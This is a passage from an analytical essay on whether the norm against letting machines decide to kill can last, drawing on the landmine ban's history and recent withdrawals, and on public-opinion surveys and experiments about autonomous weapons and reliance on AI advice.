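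The mine ban is only limited evidence of a norm against letting machines decide to kill. Campaigners won support mainly by showing what mines did to farmers and children long after wars had ended. A mine that reliably spared civilians and stopped working after a week would have been much harder to ban, even though it would still have killed soldiers without anyone deciding to. The Convention also permits mines designed to be set off by vehicles, which can kill people too.

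### How Ottawa got around the consensus rule

Governments first tried to deal with mines in the CCW, where in May 1996 they agreed on modest limits, such as requiring anti-personnel mines to be detectable. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains that the consensus rule let the states that used mines most block anything stronger.

That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference in Ottawa with 50 states and 24 observers. At the end he invited them to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban, which nobody had written yet. Canada and other small and middle powers then worked on the text with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of citizens' groups, outside the UN's usual disarmament bodies. Only governments that wanted a ban had much reason to take part.

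Negotiators finished the landmine treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and stayed out when the conference refused. Under the CCW's consensus rule, that objection would have blocked the treaty or forced the exception into it. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed, and the ban took effect on 1 March 1999. Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to negotiate outside the CCW in the same way.

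Members promised "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They had four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 32 have cleared every known minefield. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but for years even the main holdouts largely avoided using the weapon.

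Destroying those 55 million mines was a considerable achievement, because a destroyed mine can't injure anybody, whatever the army's motive for destroying it. But most of them belonged to countries that didn't expect to need them, so for its first two decades the Convention seldom had to restrain a member facing invasion.

Casualty figures are a poor test of the norm as well. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and 84 per cent of them were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar, which never joined the mine ban treaty, had the most casualties. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half, partly because civilians were returning home across land mined in earlier years.

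### Five countries leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Convention. Two weeks later Finland announced that it planned to leave too. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the UN. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, as the British demining charity MAG notes in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

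The ministers gave fairly general military reasons. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* says that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus have greatly increased, so the four countries' forces need "flexibility and freedom of choice". The ministers didn't claim that the ban had been wrong in 1997, and they promised to keep protecting civilians under the law of war.

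Finland's reasons are better documented. It joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012, after years of hesitation, and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?") examines why Finland changed its mind. It attributes the change partly to political shifts in Finland and the United States and to Finland's population and economy, but mainly to new Finnish assessments of Russian strategy and tactics drawn from the war in Ukraine.

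Finland now plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*). It had previously destroyed roughly the same number.

The threat from Russia doesn't fully explain why these countries left. Norway also borders Russia, yet it has stayed in the Convention and criticised Finland's decision to leave. Norway may need mines less because its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north. But it also hosted the talks that finished the treaty, and its leaders have more of their reputation invested in it.

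The withdrawals have met public opposition and created a practical difficulty inside NATO. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) mentions a petition against them with at least 80,000 signatures. Sweden, still a member of the Convention, interprets it so strictly that its soldiers can't plan or operate alongside Finnish mines, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026). The two armies expect to defend the same region, so one of them will have to adjust. If Sweden relaxes its interpretation, the withdrawals will have weakened the rule even in a country that remains a member.

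Elsewhere the treaty is still gaining members. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's yearly report, counted 166 states bound by it before the exits. Five have since left and Lebanon has joined, bringing the total to 162.

Lithuania had already left another treaty for similar reasons. In March 2025 it became the first country to withdraw from the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area.

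### Ukraine and the United States

Ukraine was a member of the Convention when Russia, a non-member, invaded. Russian forces have used anti-personnel mines on a huge scale, and Ukraine's foreign ministry says this gives the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". On 21 July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the Convention until the end of the war.

The Convention has no provision for the suspension Ukraine has declared, and a state that is at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal runs out remains bound until the fighting ends. The drafters evidently foresaw that governments would want to leave when the ban was hardest to keep. Several states have formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. Landmine Monitor calls it unlawful and has found that Ukrainian forces are using mines. Ukraine has so far faced no penalty beyond objections, and few governments that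 support it would want to go further.

American policy on anti-personnel mines has moved back and forth. President Obama limited their use to Korea in 2014, President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024 Biden approved sending the mines to Ukraine, and Landmine Monitor records the transfers. American officials stressed that the mines need battery power to explode and that they become inert within two weeks at most. This reduces the danger to farmers after the war, but during those two weeks either a soldier or a child can set off a mine, and nobody decides whom it kills. Makers of loitering munitions could offer a similar assurance, but it wouldn't answer the argument from human dignity.

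### What broke the two rules

Perceived military need is the most obvious common cause. The German and American navies both thought submarines could cut off an island country's supplies, and Finland's planners came to think that mines would slow a Russian attack. Norway, which also borders Russia, judged the need differently. Need also changes with technology and tactics, so a government's promise to give up a weapon is weak if it rests on no longer needing that weapon.

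Restraint looked unfair as well as dangerous when the enemy didn't follow the same rule. Russia had never joined the Ottawa Convention. Germany had accepted the submarine rules, but each side in the Atlantic could soon accuse the other of breaking them. By contrast, American planners had already decided to attack merchant ships before Pearl Harbor. Japan's attack there had nothing to do with merchant ships, and it gave the planners an occasion to act more than a reason.

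The submarine Protocol had no time limit and no procedure for leaving, so Germany loosened its orders step by step while claiming to respect the law. The five European countries instead left the Ottawa Convention openly, after votes in their parliaments and months of public notice. Leaving openly probably does less damage to a norm, since everyone can see who is still bound. But it lets a government abandon a rule without the embarrassment of breaking it, and the first exits may make the next one easier.

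Both rules were precise, as Panke and Petersohn's findings would suggest, so vagueness caused neither failure. A mine ban that required only "appropriate" human judgment might have let all five countries lay mines without leaving the treaty. The norm against letting machines decide to kill is more likely to fail in this way, with no open withdrawal for anyone to protest.

Neither rule seems to have failed because people had become used to a related civilian technology. Civilian submarines hardly existed in 1939, and civilian technology does not appear in the ministers' joint statement or among the factors that the Swedish agency identifies in Finland's decision. These cases are only weak evidence against carry-over from civilian life, because ordinary people had no everyday version of either weapon to get used to. They do show that a weapons norm can fail even when civilian habits play no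 part.

Civilian equipment did have practical effects. A merchant ship with a radio could report a submarine's position, which made it useful to the British navy and blurred the line between civilian and military ships. Human Rights Watch has reported that Russian forces in Ukraine modify commercial quadcopter drones to drop anti-personnel mines. Cheap drones built for photographers have made it easier to lay mines behind the front line, but Russia was using mines there long before it had the drones.

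## Experiments on how firm public opposition is

The US Navy dropped the submarine rules and Finland left the mine ban once each decided it needed the weapon. Researchers can put a similar choice to ordinary people by describing an autonomous weapon, telling some respondents that it is more useful or less dangerous than others are told, and seeing whether opposition falls. People who think killing by machine is forbidden should refuse the weapon whatever its benefit, while those who think it is bad but not forbidden should accept it once the benefit is large enough.

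### Carpenter's survey and Horowitz's experiment

In 2013 Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons through the polling firm YouGov. She reported the results in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* The weapons were opposed by 55 per cent and favoured by 26 per cent, and nearly 40 per cent of the whole sample were strongly opposed. Asked to explain their answers in their own words, opponents most often wrote that machines can't match human judgment of a situation, while supporters mostly mentioned protecting American troops. Active-duty troops were the most opposed, though a sample of 1,000 can't have included many of them.

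Carpenter was interested in a legal argument based on the Martens clause, a passage in the Hague Conventions. The clause says that where no specific rule exists, people remain under the protection of "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch had cited it against autonomous weapons in 2012. Lawyers disagree about what the clause requires, but campaigners would have a stronger case if most people found killing by machine repugnant.

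Critics suspected that the campaigners' slogan, "killer robots", was causing the fear. Carpenter tested this by asking half her sample about "lethal robots" and the other half about weapons in dry military language, and found almost no difference. Films could still have shaped the answers, since one undecided respondent worried about "the terminator in real life". Young and Carpenter later ran a survey experiment on science fiction and reported a mixed answer in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (2018). If opposition comes partly from films, experience with real machines could weaken it.

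Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked a similar question but gave some respondents context. Without it, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, support was 61 per cent when the weapons were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when they were described as being for attack and working no better. Support also rose when respondents were told that other countries had the weapons. Horowitz told a student newspaper, The Colgate Maroon-News, that people's moral qualms suddenly go away when they hear that adversaries are already deploying the technology. He concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

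Carpenter objected that Horowitz hadn't measured conscience at all. She argued that conscience concerns what people think is moral, not expedient, and that he had invited them to consider military benefits without mentioning civilian deaths or the long-term effects on war. In her view, he had asked people to "turn their consciences off." She compared his scenarios to asking whether to torture a prisoner to find a ticking bomb, to which some people say yes while still believing that torture is wrong.

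Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so the opinions they give without context may be barely formed. A bare question also mixes opinions about autonomy with opinions about weapons, since a pacifist will oppose an autonomous weapon just for being a weapon. He hadn't tested descriptions in which the weapons performed worse, because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed to begin with.

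Carpenter is right that people can give in to pressure and still think they did wrong, and a norm can survive that. But Horowitz's experiment is more useful for predicting whether the norm will last, because a government that wants these weapons will describe them much as he did, as effective and good for the troops.

Horowitz later helped to narrow the disagreement with *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey 2026), which sorts people by whether they hold their view as a moral conviction and whether they object to the weapon itself or to its results. In two national surveys, moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. So a sincere moral objection isn't necessarily permanent. A woman who opposes autonomous weapons because she expects them to kill more children could come to demand them if they killed fewer.

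### If another country builds them first

Later polls support Horowitz's finding about foreign possession. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent favoured it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations had developed the weapons first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent opposed. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, which says Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025. An earlier survey by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found a similar shift in support for AI for warfare in general, from 30 to 45 per cent.

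In *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, support for developing autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Fear of an enemy is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one, since an ally's weapons pose little threat. People may also take an ally's programme as a sign that respectable countries develop such weapons, which is how Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to spread. If so, each country that fields the weapons makes them a little more acceptable elsewhere.

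In the same experiment, competition from other countries didn't reduce support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Many people apparently want a ban that binds every country but don't want their own to hold back alone. A University of Maryland survey also found support for an international ban, and Carpenter's complaint about one-sided questions doesn't apply to it, because respondents judged arguments from both sides. The university's security studies centre, CISSM, reports that 60 to 64 per cent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the claims that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that restraint could give enemies an advantage. The arguments for a treaty were convincing to 74 to 81 per cent. After judging the arguments, 74 per cent wanted the United States to work for a ban. According to the Program for Public Consultation's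 *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a UN agency would monitor and enforce the proposed ban.

This looks more like support for an arms control agreement than like a taboo. People who found the weapons unthinkable wouldn't want to build them even if China had. Conditional restraint can still last a long time, but only while people believe the other side is also holding back.

### A choice between two drones

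*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, is the most direct test of whether opposition depends on how well the machines perform. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. A commander has found a suspected training camp in a village and can strike it with either of two drones. A human pilot picks the target for one drone, and a computer program does so for the other. Respondents chose which drone the commander should use.

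The researchers randomly divided the sample into five groups. The control group received no information about how often each drone mistakes civilians for insurgents, and only 7 per cent of its members chose the autonomous drone. Three groups read that data from earlier operations showed the risk of such mistakes was equal for both drones, modestly higher for the remote-controlled one, or much higher for the remote-controlled one. The fifth group read that the risk was equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths.

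The results are odds ratios. Odds compare the number of people who choose something with the number who don't, so 7 per cent means odds of 7 to 93. Telling participants that the risks were equal doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous drone, raising the share who chose it to about 13 per cent. Making the remote-controlled drone modestly riskier multiplied the odds by another 10.2, raising the share to about 61 per cent. Making it much riskier multiplied them by only 1.2, which could easily be due to chance. The doubling is less certain than the 10.2-fold increase because it disappears when the researchers weight the sample to match the population.

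Making the machine slightly safer was therefore enough to turn almost unanimous opposition into majority support. Most of these people treated killing by machine as a drawback that could be outweighed. But roughly a third still preferred the human pilot after reading that he was more likely to hit civilians, and a wider gap in risk changed few of their minds. Some of them probably hold the strong claim and refuse on principle, while others may not have believed the figures.

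Disbelief would be understandable, because people already expect machines to do worse. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time and the remote-controlled one about 37 per cent. Even those who thought the two equally risky tended to prefer the human pilot, so expected errors don't fully explain the opposition.

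Concern about responsibility had surprisingly little influence. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, most people thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief didn't predict which drone they chose. Assuring people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no detectable difference either. Perhaps the assurance was too weak, or people doubt that anyone is ever punished for a drone strike.

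Human dignity mattered somewhat more. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants answered questions about dignity, including whether an autonomous execution machine would violate that of prisoners. Those with stronger concerns were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link was weaker in the groups where that drone was safer. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, though 41 per cent thought that death by computer program was less ethical. People do have moral objections, but they rarely express them in the terms philosophers use. One person wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

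These findings seem to conflict with the reasons opponents give pollsters. Amnesty International (2019) reported that two-thirds of the opponents in an international poll were most concerned that machines killing people would "cross a moral line". Both results can be true, because people may sincerely believe that there is a line and still accept crossing it when the alternative is more civilian deaths.

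The scenario may have made crossing it easier, since the targets were insurgents and respondents who answered "neither" then had to pick a drone anyway. A follow-up announced in February 2026, *Mind over Metal* by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested whether the type of target matters. It ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the type of enemy made no significant difference. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, so sensitivity to error rates is apparently not limited to Americans. Overall support was higher in China.

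### The same test for nuclear weapons

In similar experiments, many Americans did not treat nuclear weapons as forbidden either. In one scenario by Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), the United States could attack a terrorist laboratory in Syria with nuclear or conventional weapons. The nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100, and 39 per cent of respondents still preferred it. Sagan and Valentino (2017) found that a majority would back a nuclear attack killing two million Iranian civilians if they believed it would save 20,000 American soldiers.

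The nuclear taboo has lasted even though public opposition to nuclear use is conditional, so a weapons norm evidently doesn't need unconditional public opposition to survive. Soft opposition to autonomous weapons therefore doesn't by itself show that the norm will fail.

In a newer experiment, *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) found much firmer opposition to nuclear use. It used a conjoint design, in which respondents compare options whose features all vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. In January 2023, 1,046 Americans compared ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a conflict with Japan. The strikes differed in the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths. Respondents rated their approval of each strike from 1 to 5 and picked one from each pair.

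| Change to the strike | Change in approval (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapon | −0.91 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapon | −0.76 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapon | −0.73 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapon | −0.24 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
| 95 per cent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |

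In these estimates, changing a conventional weapon to a nuclear, biological or chemical one reduced approval more than the largest increase in deaths did, although Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence and respondents said the same about themselves. People were judging the category of weapon as well as its effects. When a nuclear strike was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one had only moderate odds, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76 per cent of the time.

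Part of this effect may still come from the deaths people expect. "A massive amount" is vague, and people may well imagine more deaths when the weapon is nuclear. The enemy in this experiment also had nuclear weapons, unlike the terrorists in Syria, and respondents could choose among six kinds of weapon. Earlier studies often offered one nuclear and one conventional option, which may have led people to weigh pros and cons.

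Survey findings on chemical weapons also conflict. Smetana and colleagues (2023) found Americans more averse to chemical than to nuclear weapons, the reverse of the order here. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) judged that many people who profess the taboo against chemical weapons are insincere.

Allison and colleagues did not test autonomous weapons but suggest that future research should. Their ranking allows only a guess at where these weapons might fall. People disliked weapons they regarded as horrifying and indiscriminate, and a missile wounds its victims in the same way whether a person or a machine chose the target. Most countries ban cluster munitions, yet approval fell much less for these than for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and fewer than a third of respondents strongly supported banning them. Autonomous weapons could easily meet the same mild disapproval. But almost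 nobody in Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's control group chose the autonomous drone, so whether a weapon is autonomous does matter to people when they know nothing else. That experiment also offered only two options, and a longer list might have revealed firmer opposition.

### Sponsors and wording

In March 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 American adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy advocacy group. The group had a stake in the answers. According to its press release (Rocco (2026), in *New Poll*), its president had just signed a letter to Congress about the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which was partly over autonomous weapons.

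The release led with the finding that 75 per cent want decisions about lethal force to "involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. That is close to the weak claim about human responsibility, which the Pentagon also accepts. When asked the harder question of whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life in war, 57 per cent said no and 29 per cent said yes, according to the full results in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Opposition to machines deciding alone was therefore 18 points lower than support for human judgment in general. Horowitz's results suggest that more people would have said yes if the question had given a military reason for doing so.

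In international polls, opposition depends a lot on how the weapons are described. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a 2018 poll about weapons that, unlike today's drones, would choose and attack targets without human intervention. Opposition was 37 per cent in India, 52 per cent in the United States, 60 per cent in China and 65 per cent in Peru.

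Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found an AI-controlled defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield by itself. In every country this was the least accepted of six military uses of AI, but the average answer fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Calling the system a defence and its targets "enemy units" probably made it sound closer to shooting down missiles than to hunting people, and governments are likely to choose similar words.

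### From survey answers to real decisions

A survey of voters is a poor substitute for one of the generals and ministers who choose weapons, because research summarised by the Peace Research Center Prague shows substantial gaps between elites and the public in support for nuclear and chemical strikes. The centre's researchers also find that people take cues on arms control from experts and politicians, so public opinion may follow a government's decision as well as shape it. Still, leaders do pay attention to public opinion. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which polling data changed politicians' views and public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force.

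Respondents also answer in safety, when nobody they know is under fire, and the researchers give them the error rates as facts. In a war, the army would announce an error rate, the victims' families would dispute it, and few people could check it. Fear for their own soldiers might make the public more permissive than any experiment suggests, while footage of an autonomous weapon hitting a school might make it less permissive.

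It is also hard to say whether opposition has changed, because each poll covered a different list of countries. Ipsos found 56 per cent opposed in 23 countries in 2017 and 61 per cent in 26 countries in 2018, which Amnesty International described as growing opposition. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that the figure was 62 per cent in 28 countries by December 2020, in a poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Some of the increase may come from the countries added.

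In the United States, 48 per cent of Horowitz's respondents in 2015 opposed autonomous weapons and 38 per cent favoured them when given no context. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 48 per cent were opposed and 39 per cent in favour. Americans became far more familiar with AI in those ten years, so if using AI in civilian life made people much more willing to accept it in weapons, opposition might have fallen. However, the samples and questions differed, and the war in Ukraine and rivalry with China could also have changed opinion.

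## Surveys on whether comfort with civilian AI carries over to weapons

American opposition to autonomous weapons was about as high in 2025 as in 2015. But heavy users of AI might have become more accepting while other people became less so, leaving the average unchanged. Several research teams have therefore compared individuals to see whether people who use, understand or like AI in civilian life are also more willing to let machines fight. Their results differ, largely because using AI, understanding it and liking it are different things.

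### Two American surveys from before chatbots

For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults in autumn 2018 and another 1,000 in autumn 2020 about four uses of autonomy. For the weapons question, respondents were asked to imagine systems that could target and fire with no human input after activation. Answers were scored from 1 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support), with a midpoint of 2.5.

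| Use | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 2.354 | 2.411 |
| Surgery | 2.482 | 2.374 |
| Cyber defence | 2.568 | 2.362 |
| Weapons | 2.199 | 2.030 |

*COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2022), which used the same surveys, reports that the share of people who supported the weapons fell from 40.7 per cent in 2018 to 31 per cent in 2020. Weapons had the least support in both years. Support for vehicles rose from 47.7 to 49.9 per cent, a change small enough that it could be chance.

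The public seems to have grown more comfortable with self-driving cars and more opposed to autonomous weapons, but whatever lowered support for weapons wasn't specific to lethal force. Support for automated cyber defence, which kills nobody, fell from 59 to 48 per cent, and support for automated surgery fell too. Exposure to civilian AI probably wasn't the cause either, since Horowitz and colleagues saw no advance in those two years that the public would have noticed.

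Comparing individuals is more useful. In 2020 the researchers scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, with one point each for using it at home, using it at work, letting it pick music or films, and correctly answering each of two quiz questions. Almost two-thirds of the sample scored 0 or 1. After adjustment for age, sex, education, party and several other differences, each extra point was associated with 0.093 more support for vehicles, 0.100 more for surgery and 0.061 more for cyber defence. For weapons the figure was −0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

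This is the best evidence in these surveys that comfort with civilian AI does not carry over to weapons. The same people answered all four questions, and those more familiar with AI were more supportive on three of them but not on the one about killing.

The index adds together use and knowledge of AI, which were linked to support for weapons in opposite directions. People who used AI at home or at work were somewhat more supportive, by 0.088 points. Horowitz and colleagues describe this link as significant at the 5 per cent level, but their appendix marks it only at the looser 10 per cent level. People who did better on the knowledge quiz were less supportive (−0.143). The two largely cancel out, so the combined index has almost no link to support.

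The quiz result deserves little weight because the quiz was hard. One question asked which of four statistical techniques was not an example of supervised learning, and many correct answers must have been guesses. The link with everyday use is also uncertain. It is about as large as the one for cyber defence (0.080), which wasn't significant, and roughly half the size of those for vehicles and surgery. The analysis included 886 people, too few to distinguish a small effect of everyday use from none.

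### Handing over the driving

Horowitz and colleagues also tested for what they call a delegation effect, in which people who are used to giving up control of a task to another person are more willing to let a machine do it. They looked at users of ride-sharing apps, who already let a stranger drive. Among the 564 people who had never used such an app, 42 per cent supported autonomous vehicles. Among users, support was above 60 per cent, whether they rode a few times a year or almost daily.

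Other evidence for the effect is weaker. The 123 people without a driving licence also leave driving to others, but they were only slightly keener on autonomous vehicles than licence holders were, and the difference could be due to chance. Autonomous surgery was no more popular than autonomous vehicles, although the researchers had expected it to be, because nearly everybody leaves surgery to somebody else. They suggest surgery is a poor comparison because it is rare and the patient has little choice.

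There are good reasons to doubt that the effect would extend to killing. A passenger in a self-driving car chooses to ride, gains something from the trip and bears much of the risk, while the person a weapon attacks hasn't agreed to any of it. Most civilians have also never had to decide whether to kill, so they have no experience of handing that decision over.

The appendix to *Adopting AI* complicates this, because use of ride-sharing apps predicted support for autonomous weapons almost as strongly as support for autonomous vehicles (0.146 against 0.185), and more strongly than support for autonomous surgery (0.089). Being used to rides from strangers seems an unlikely reason to support autonomous weapons. It seems more likely that people who use these apps differ from others in some general way, such as tolerance of risk, or income, which the regressions left out. If so, the gap between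 users and non-users in support for autonomous vehicles may also have little to do with delegation. Whatever the cause, this civilian habit and support for autonomous weapons were associated in 2020.

The civilian and military uses also drew support from partly different groups. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of autonomous vehicles but more supportive of autonomous weapons. People with more education were more supportive of autonomous vehicles and surgery, but not of autonomous weapons.

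All these answers predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In 2020, "using AI" often meant following a film recommendation. Few respondents had talked to a machine that could write their letters or argue with them, so the surveys can't show how that kind of familiarity affects views on weapons.

### Liking AI and liking military AI

Newer surveys find a much stronger link, but with people's opinions of AI rather than their use of it. *AI on the Battlefield?* surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that those who supported AI in general were much more likely to support lethal autonomous weapons. So were people who approved of militarism and American dominance, and people who saw other countries as competitors. These links are correlations, unlike the study's result about foreign weapons programmes, which came from an experiment.

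Jungherr and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, from their January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI:

- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying possible targets for air strikes
- suggesting ways to attack during combat
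- running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention

The researchers then examined what best predicted the ratings: respondents' views of AI in general, their moral views on machines that kill, or their views of military force. They measured the moral views with questions such as whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

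Opinions of AI in general were much more strongly associated with ratings of the six military uses than were hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force, or principled opposition to killing by machine. With everything else in the model held equal, people who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher on a seven-point scale rated the military uses 0.45 points higher on average. Being one point more hawkish went with ratings 0.17 points higher, while a one-point difference in principled opposition went with almost no difference (−0.01).

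Five of the six uses involve no machine that kills by itself, so moral objections to such machines mostly did not apply. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers looked at the autonomous defence system alone. The table gives both sets of results, with the three predictors on a common scale so that their sizes are comparable.

| Respondent's view | Link with support for all six uses | Link with support for the autonomous lethal system |
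|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| AI is a risk to society | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Killing by machine is wrong in principle | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Principled opposition does matter for the one use it concerns. Jungherr and colleagues point out that a question about an attacking weapon, rather than a defence system, would probably have brought out more of it. Even so, a favourable view of AI mattered about four times as much, and it mattered more for this system than for the six uses together. This gives reason to doubt that moral conviction will protect the norm while enthusiasm for AI grows.

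Foreign policy views had smaller and less consistent effects. People with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Support was also higher among people who distrusted Russia in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, and among people who trusted the United States in Britain and the United States itself. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries; the rest was between people in the same country.

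Puzzlingly, people who thought AI more dangerous were slightly more willing to see armies use it. The researchers suggest that such people may think their country needs a powerful technology that its rivals will have. Another possible explanation is that some respondents give high numbers to most questions. This would make support appear to rise with both perceived benefits and perceived risks, and would make principled opposition look weaker than it is. The link between perceived benefits and support is probably too strong to come from this alone, but the true link could be weaker than measured.

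Jungherr and colleagues conclude that experience with "smart toasters" might matter more than fear of killer robots, but their data don't show this. The survey asked whether AI would help the economy grow, governments plan, parties reach voters and humanity deal with threats to its existence. These are opinions about society, which people can hold without having used a chatbot.

### How the findings fit together

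In the American surveys of 2018 and 2020 and the nine-country survey of 2026, autonomous weapons were the least popular of the AI uses covered. Support for them was also linked to general political outlook, whether researchers measured it by party or by hawkishness. The findings appear to conflict on whether comfort with civilian AI carries over to weapons. Familiarity with AI had no clear link with support for weapons in 2020, but a favourable view of AI had a strong one in 2026.

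Both results can be true. An office worker may think AI is bad for the country but use it all day because her employer insists on it, and a retired engineer may expect it to cure diseases without ever using it himself. If support for autonomous weapons depends on what people think of AI, its spread into daily life will increase that support only if it improves their opinion of AI, which may not happen. Horowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 18 per cent of Americans were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. Bad experiences with civilian AI could even reduce support for the weapons.

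The results may also conflict because attitudes have changed since 2020, the surveys covered different countries, or the wording about a defence system was milder. None of these surveys used the same questions before and after chatbots spread, so they can't show which explanation is right.

Hadlington, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context*, object to relying on general opinions of AI. They note that a person's general appetite for risk poorly predicts which particular risks he takes, and they expect general attitudes to AI to miss much of what people think about AI in defence. They built a separate 15-item questionnaire on military AI, using answers from 1,590 people. The large coefficients in the nine-country survey suggest that general opinions still predict a good deal. Perhaps people fall back on them because they know so little about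 the weapons, as Jungherr's team assumes. If so, the link could weaken once autonomous weapons are in the news every week and people form opinions about them directly.

### Relying on a machine's advice

A person can oppose autonomous weapons in a survey and still accept whatever target a computer recommends. Psychologists call relying too much on such advice automation bias, and rejecting it without good reason algorithm aversion. Both matter for decision-support systems, where the norm depends on a human actually judging the machine's proposal.

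Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training.

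Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, measured by a score combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The figure peaked at 25 per cent for people with some background and dropped to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate how much they know.

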